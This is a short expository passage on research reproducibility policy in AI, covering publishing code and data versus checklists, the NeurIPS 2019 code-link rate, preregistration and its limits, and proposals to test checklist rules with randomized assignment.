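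A requirement to publish data and code is easier to enforce than a checklist because someone can open the files. NeurIPS 2019 had both a code policy and a checklist, and 74.4% of the final versions of accepted papers linked to code. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of that was due to the policy. Publishing raw results also lets readers run their own checks, even if the authors filled in the checklist carelessly.

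Preregistration, in which researchers publish their planned analysis before collecting the data, is still rare in AI research, and no comparable figures seem to exist for it there. The available evidence comes from single cases. When psychologists repeated their own study of political extremism with a fixed plan, the result disappeared. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's best-of-n equation passed its advance test. These cases show that fixing the analysis first can expose a weak finding or strengthen a good one, but they don't show whether requiring it would change what most researchers do.

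As *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out, a preregistered plan is still only one of the possible analyses. Preregistration prevents the data from influencing the choice of analysis, but it doesn't show whether another reasonable choice would have given a different answer. A team can address both problems by preregistering one main analysis along with the alternatives it will run.

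Conferences could measure the effect of such rules by randomly assigning submissions to different versions of a checklist, for instance with and without a required file of raw results. People who don't know which version each paper was assigned could then check what the final papers report.
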